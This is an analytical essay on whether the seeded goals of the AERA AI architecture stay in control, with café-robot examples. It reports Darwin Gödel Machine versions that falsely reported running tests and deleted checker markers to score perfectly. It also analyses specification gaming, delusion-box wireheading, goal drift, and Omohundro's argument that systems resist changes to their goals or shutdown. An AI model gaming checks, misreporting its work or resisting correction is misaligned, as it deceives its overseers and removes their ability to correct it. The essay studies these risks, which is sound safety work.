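A different reply is to keep the first errors small. Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015), in *Safe Baby AGI*, argue that no mathematical guarantee is possible for a fallible system that adapts to an unknown environment, but that any practical system of general intelligence will start out like a baby, with little knowledge and few resources. Its developers can keep it in a confined or virtual world, monitor what it learns, reset it if necessary, and limit its development to what they are comfortable with. Bieger and colleagues do not expect a single step to take a system from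 relatively harmless to a threat to humanity, so people should have time to intervene.

This is a reasonable answer to fears of a sudden global catastrophe, but it covers fewer of the errors that matter for AERA. Its designers want it to control cars and power grids, where a beginner's mistake can kill someone. They also require it to work for long periods without their intervention after it leaves the laboratory. According to Nivel and colleagues, no outside operator can control such a system directly, and people can only give it instructions, which it evaluates using what it knows. The prototype was easier to command because hand-written programs obeyed its programmer's spoken orders. Developers who rely on intervention would need to keep such a control, or at least an off switch, outside the part that learns.

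S1's training suggests a way to make a beginner less dangerous. S1 watched people for up to 20 hours and took over only once it predicted all the main events accurately, so its models had a track record of predictions before it acted on them. But watching tests a model only in the situations that the people being watched create. A robot that watches a careful waiter, for example, never sees what happens when someone sprays uncovered bread.

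Bieger and colleagues also cast doubt on whether a system can be controlled through its seed. They write that its response to new situations depends mostly on how experience has shaped its original motivations and knowledge, and that nobody can predict its longer-term behaviour even with the full source code. If they are right, keeping the drives unchanged is not enough to determine what the system will do, and its education matters as much as its seed.

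Newer systems have tested self-rewriting without proof. In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own program, tries each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Some versions, however, reported running tests that they never ran. When the researchers set the agent to fix this, one version removed the markers that their checker used to detect the false reports, and got a perfect score without solving the problem. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, identify another weakness of such methods: a version that scores well on a benchmark is not necessarily the one whose descendants will improve most. AERA could not use the Darwin Gödel Machine's trick, because its executive scores every prediction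 and learned code cannot edit the executive, but its models do control the sensors that supply the evidence.

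## How a seeded goal could lose its influence

A drive can stay as its designers wrote it and still stop affecting what the system does. The second premise in the argument for AERA's design is that the system ranks all its work by its goals. Even if it does, the ranking can postpone work on one goal indefinitely, or lead the system to pursue that goal in a way the designers never intended.

The system may neglect a drive if its deadline is distant, give it little effort if it is hard to fulfil, produce an observable sign that it is fulfilled instead of fulfilling it, or keep pursuing sub-goals that no longer serve it. These are inferences from the published rules. Nobody has reported seeing any of them in AERA, and no title in the AERA project's list of publications mentions a test for them.

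### Neglect: constraints with distant deadlines

Suppose a program in the café robot's seed issues a constraint once an hour not to bump into guests, covering the next hour. U is 10 seconds, and nothing in memory extends further ahead than this constraint. With 3,600 seconds left, the constraint has an urgency of 1 − 3600/3610 = 10/3610, or about 0.003. An order due in 60 seconds has an urgency of 1 − 60/3610, or about 0.98.

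The quickest way to deliver the order leads through a crowd, and the robot's models predict that it will bump into someone. The 2013 rule for conflicts compares the expected values of the two goals. If their likelihoods are equal, the order's expected value is about 350 times the constraint's, so the executive commits to the route. Even with the maximum likelihood of 1, the constraint would have the higher expected value only if the order's likelihood were below 0.3%. With equal likelihoods, every new order of this kind can override the constraint until the constraint has less than a minute left.

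Equation 1 bases a goal's urgency on when its time interval ends. This suits an order, which the robot can deliver at any time before the deadline, but it is a problem for a constraint, which has to hold throughout its interval and which the robot can break within the next second.

The best defense of AERA is that its designers decide how often a drive returns and how long it lasts. If the program issues the constraint every 5 seconds, each time covering the next 10 seconds, the constraint's urgency never falls below 0.997, as long as something else in memory extends an hour ahead. The designers can also set the constraint's likelihood to 1, while the order's likelihood stays below 1 because it depends on learned models. The constraint then outranks every order that is due in a minute.

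However, this constraint covers only the next 10 seconds. If the robot's plan involves spilling water that a guest will slip on 70 seconds later, the plan conflicts with no current goal. The designers could issue a series of constraints covering later intervals. These would take priority over an order with a likelihood of 0.8 for harm up to about 13 minutes ahead, or only 68 seconds ahead if the most distant deadline in memory were 90 seconds away. Neither period would cover slow harm, such as food poisoning hours later.

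Equation 5 could undo part of the repair, because it lowers a goal's value when the system predicts that the desired state will occur anyway. A robot in a quiet café predicts that it won't bump into anyone, so the constraint against collisions may have little value when the executive compares it with a risky plan. Nivel and colleagues do not explain whether a simulated prediction of a collision would raise the value again. In the Replicode specification, the executive doesn't make this comparison, because it discards any plan that would make a committed goal fail.

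The closest observation is evidence against a seeded goal losing its influence. When S1 interrupted a slow interviewee, a goal for the end of the interview affected S1's actions before the deadline. But the recorded interviews lasted only about three minutes, which is a much easier test than an hour.

### Difficulty: vital goals without a reliable route

A goal's expected value also falls as its likelihood falls, so a vital goal that the system doesn't know how to reach gets less processing than an easy one. The effect is strongest for rare emergencies, because a model for a rare event has made few predictions and so has low reliability, even if all of them were correct.

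Suppose a pan catches fire in the café, and the robot has 60 seconds to put it out. It has seen this done once. Its plan needs three models, each of which has been right in its only case and so has a reliability of 0.5. The likelihood of success is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Refilling the sugar in the same time needs one model, which has been right 30 times out of 30, so its likelihood of success is 0.97. Although all four models have perfect records, the robot gives refilling the sugar nearly eight times the value of putting out the fire. With a likelihood threshold of 0.4, the robot cannot finish planning for the fire, because its second sub-goal has a likelihood of 0.25.

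A low value can also perpetuate itself, because a goal that gets little effort rarely succeeds, and the system learns how to reach a goal from unexpected successes.

Nivel and colleagues could reply that a system short of time shouldn't waste it on goals it can't reach. When there is time to spare, the scheduler also runs low-ranked jobs, and the system gets another chance each time the drive returns.

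This reply is reasonable for hopeless goals, but a low likelihood doesn't mean that further planning is useless. Suppose one more second of planning would raise the likelihood of putting out the fire from 0.125 to 0.3, and that of refilling the sugar from 0.97 to 0.98. Planning for the fire would be the better use of that second even if the two goals were equally important. AERA's formulas favour the sugar because they measure how likely success is, not how much difference more processing would make.

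Designers could reduce the problem by giving the seed a dependable response for each vital drive, such as a model that links pressing the alarm button to the arrival of the fire brigade. They would have to exempt this model from the routine that deletes the least recently used models, since the robot might not need it for years. The experiments did not test any of this, because S1 took over only once it could predict the main events of the interview and so never had to pursue a vital goal with unreliable models.

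### Stand-ins: earning the thanks without the service

The system can also give a drive plenty of attention and still defeat the drive's purpose, because it pursues only the observable sign that stands in for the drive. S1 earned the interviewer's thanks honestly, but the rules don't make it prefer honest methods.

Suppose the café robot has a drive to please guests, and a "thank you" counts as success. A father asks his daughter, "What do you say?", and she thanks the robot, though it hasn't brought her anything. No model predicted this, so the robot builds one in which the question leads to thanks. (The designers would first have to correct the learning incentive for goals, which is never positive as printed.) Adults may not respond to the question, but the robot can learn a precondition that limits the model to children.

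If the new model reaches a reliability of 0.8, asking the question has a 0.8 likelihood of earning thanks. Earning thanks by serving depends on a chain of three models, each with the same reliability, so its likelihood is 0.8³, or 0.512. If the deadlines are equal, the redundancy rule therefore cancels the sub-goal of serving, and the robot asks children what they say instead of serving.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau examine a more direct shortcut, in which an agent controls its own inputs. They add a "delusion box" to the agent's environment. All the agent's observations pass through the box, which the agent can program to change them.

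One of their agents is goal-seeking. It succeeds when its observations meet a certain condition, and each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose it needs *l* steps to reach the goal honestly, and the shortest series of observations that would count as success has *s* steps. The agent will use the box at the latest when

probability that the box exists > 2ˢ⁻ˡ

For example, if the honest route takes 10 steps and the fake one takes 3, the agent would fake its success even if it thought the box had only a 1/128 chance (less than 1%) of existing.

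Agents that seek reward or correct predictions also use the box. Only an agent that seeks knowledge does not use it constantly, because observations it programs itself teach it little about the rest of the world. Ring and Orseau add that a Gödel machine would not prevent this behaviour. A proof that a change increases utility offers no protection if faked observations also count towards utility.

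AERA resembles the goal-seeking agent because its executive uses facts in memory, many of which come from sensors, to determine whether a goal has succeeded. If the café robot played a recording of "thank you" through its loudspeaker and the speech recogniser attributed the words to a guest, the executive would count the goal as a success.

However, the result doesn't apply directly to AERA. Ring and Orseau's agents are idealised. They weigh all possible futures, which no real computer could do, and they have already explored enough to suspect that the box exists. They also maximise a utility function, which AERA does not. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares the box with an experiment in which rats pressed a bar to stimulate the reward centre in their own brains. He finds the analogy exact only for agents with a reward signal, which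 AERA lacks.

The best defense of AERA is that it is bad at finding shortcuts, because it does not experiment and has to come across them by accident or see someone else use them. Learned code also cannot edit the top-level model or the procedure that scores goals. Designers can choose signs that are harder to fake, or add a drive that a shortcut would violate, such as a drive not to pester guests. These measures make shortcuts rarer, but once the system has found one, the executive will reject it only if it conflicts with a more valuable goal or a better route is available.

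### Drift: sub-goals that outlive their purpose

A drive could also lose influence to goals that once served it. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Pei Wang calls this "goal alienation" and considers it inevitable in any truly intelligent system.

His own system, NARS, derives a new goal from an existing goal and a belief that achieving the new one will lead to the existing one. Before deciding whether to pursue the new goal, it adjusts a number that represents how desirable the event is, given all the goals it has considered. If the number is high enough, the event becomes a goal in its own right. NARS keeps no permanent link between this goal and its parent, so the goal can continue after the parent has ended and may even interfere with the parent.

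Wang gives two reasons for this design. A system with limited resources cannot keep track of where all its goals came from, and a derived goal may still be useful for something else. He compares the design with what the psychologist Gordon Allport called functional autonomy, in which a person takes up an activity as a means to an end and later continues it for its own sake. Wang thinks much of what people value in art, music and games arose this way.

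Unlike NARS, AERA cancels a goal's sub-goals and their jobs when the goal succeeds or fails. Suppose the café robot moves some chairs out of the aisle to get to table 4. In NARS, keeping the aisle clear could become a lasting goal, even when guests want to sit there, whereas AERA drops the sub-goal once the goal of reaching table 4 has succeeded or failed. This is a strong safeguard against drift, and it has little downside because the models remain in memory and can produce the sub-goal again when the robot needs it.

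Read literally, the 2013 paper says that the executive establishes a goal's outcome only at the goal's deadline. If the deadline is at 80 seconds and a guest shuts the side door at 10 seconds, the robot's sub-goals could last another 70 seconds, although Equation 5 should lower their value.

The other gap is more serious, because cancelling a sub-goal does not reverse what the system has already done to achieve it. If a model raises the likelihood threshold to get the robot through the lunch rush, the threshold stays high until another command lowers it, even after the sub-goal is cancelled. This could keep the robot from acting on its drive for tidiness all afternoon.

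AERA's rule also limits how long a sub-goal lasts but doesn't ensure that it was a good idea. Wang warns that even if every goal is derived from a benign one, achieving a derived goal can make the original impossible, because the belief that connected them may be wrong. A system could avoid this by deriving only goals it can prove consistent with the originals, but Wang thinks such a system would have no intelligence. He concludes that designers have to shape a system's experience as well as its original goals.

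### Three meanings of staying in control

The claim that AERA's drives stay in control can mean three different things:

- **Storage:** the drive and its top-level model are still in memory, unchanged.
- **Influence:** the drive still affects which jobs run first and which plans the executive commits to.
- **Purpose:** the system's behaviour still achieves what the designers wanted when they wrote the drive.

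A drive can pass one of these tests and fail another:

| Situation | Storage | Influence | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A task overrides an hour-long constraint | Yes | Very little until the deadline is near | No |
| The robot has no reliable way to put out a fire | Yes | Little, and none below the likelihood threshold | Unlikely |
| The robot prompts children to thank it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The likelihood threshold stays high after the rush | Yes | No | No |

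The second premise, about influence, holds completely for the robot that prompts children to thank it. The drive to please guests determines everything the robot does, even though the children get no food.

Each meaning also needs its own evidence. Designers can check storage by inspecting the memory. To measure influence, they could give the same recorded inputs to two copies of the system, one of them without the drive, and compare the jobs and commands that follow. They cannot measure purpose from inside the system, because the system represents their intention only as the drive and the sign they chose for it. People have to judge purpose from the system's behaviour, especially in situations where the sign does not reliably show whether the purpose has been achieved.

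Steunebrink recommends pressure tests partly to develop a system's understanding of its constraints, and his slides call for identifying the internal components that produce understanding. AERA's reliability values record only whether predictions came true, so the model that prompts children for thanks would score well even though the values do not measure understanding.

### Would the system protect its own goals?

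In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argues that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their goals without being designed to. He uses "drive" differently from AERA's designers, to mean a tendency that appears in a system of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". If he is right, a capable system would resist at least some of the ways its goals could lose influence over its behavior.

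Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explains the reasoning:

1. A system that pursues a goal judges changes to itself by their effect on that goal.
2. Changing the goal would make the system act against its present goal for the rest of its existence, so it avoids such changes.
3. A system with several goals has to weigh them against each other. Unless it behaves as if it were maximising a single utility function, it can lose resources for nothing. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever.
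4. A system that improves itself will look for such weaknesses and remove them. It therefore comes to resemble a utility maximiser, which protects its utility function because changing it would usually lead to less of what it values now.

Omohundro applies his claim to systems of every kind, including production systems, which consist of rules that react to data. AERA is written in Replicode, and Nivel and Thórisson describe Replicode systems as distributed production systems, so Omohundro's claim covers AERA.

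AERA has the weakness in step 3. In the café, a longer dishwasher programme was enough to reverse the order of two goals. Someone who kept changing the programme could therefore make the robot switch its priority back and forth between the side door and table 4, wasting its battery and finishing neither task.

But step 4 doesn't follow for the 2013 design. The formulas belong to the fixed executive, and learning starts from surprises about particular events, not from a search for inconsistent preferences. Omohundro expects an intelligent system to treat such barriers as problems to solve, for instance by building another agent to make the changes it cannot make itself. AERA would need models of programming and of its own executive to do this. S1 learned nothing close to such models, although a far more capable successor might learn them.

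Steps 1 and 2 do not require a utility function. If AERA had a model predicting that switching off a drive would make a current goal fail, backward chaining could produce the sub-goal of keeping the drive on. This could happen only if the current goal's deadline came after the switch-off. The short deadlines that prevent neglect therefore also remove the motive for self-protection. For example, a constraint that lasts 10 seconds gives the system no reason to protect tomorrow's constraints.

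Designers may welcome this, because they might want to correct a drive later. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a text on Omohundro's website, describes a chess robot that resists a change that would make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. A long-lasting drive such as "keep operating successfully" could give AERA a similar motive to resist being changed or switched off.

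Omohundro allows for some exceptions. If storing the utility function takes significant resources, a system might delete parts it doesn't expect to use. A system that is about to be shut down might accept new goals if this preserved some of the old ones. AERA's suspension of less important drives under overload has a similar effect, but a threshold triggers it, rather than the system's judgement that doing so would serve its goals.

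A system that protected its goals as Omohundro describes could still neglect a constraint or give up on a fire, because neither requires any change to the drive. Whether it would avoid stand-ins depends on how the designers define success. Omohundro's chess robot has a register that counts its wins. If its goal is to maximize that count, it can increase the number without playing, but if its goal is to win actual games, it has no reason to do so. AERA's drives describe the world, like the goal of winning actual games, but the executive judges their success by facts in memory, which are like the count in the register. A café robot that protected its goals would therefore protect the "thank you" as its measure of success, whether or not the guests were pleased.
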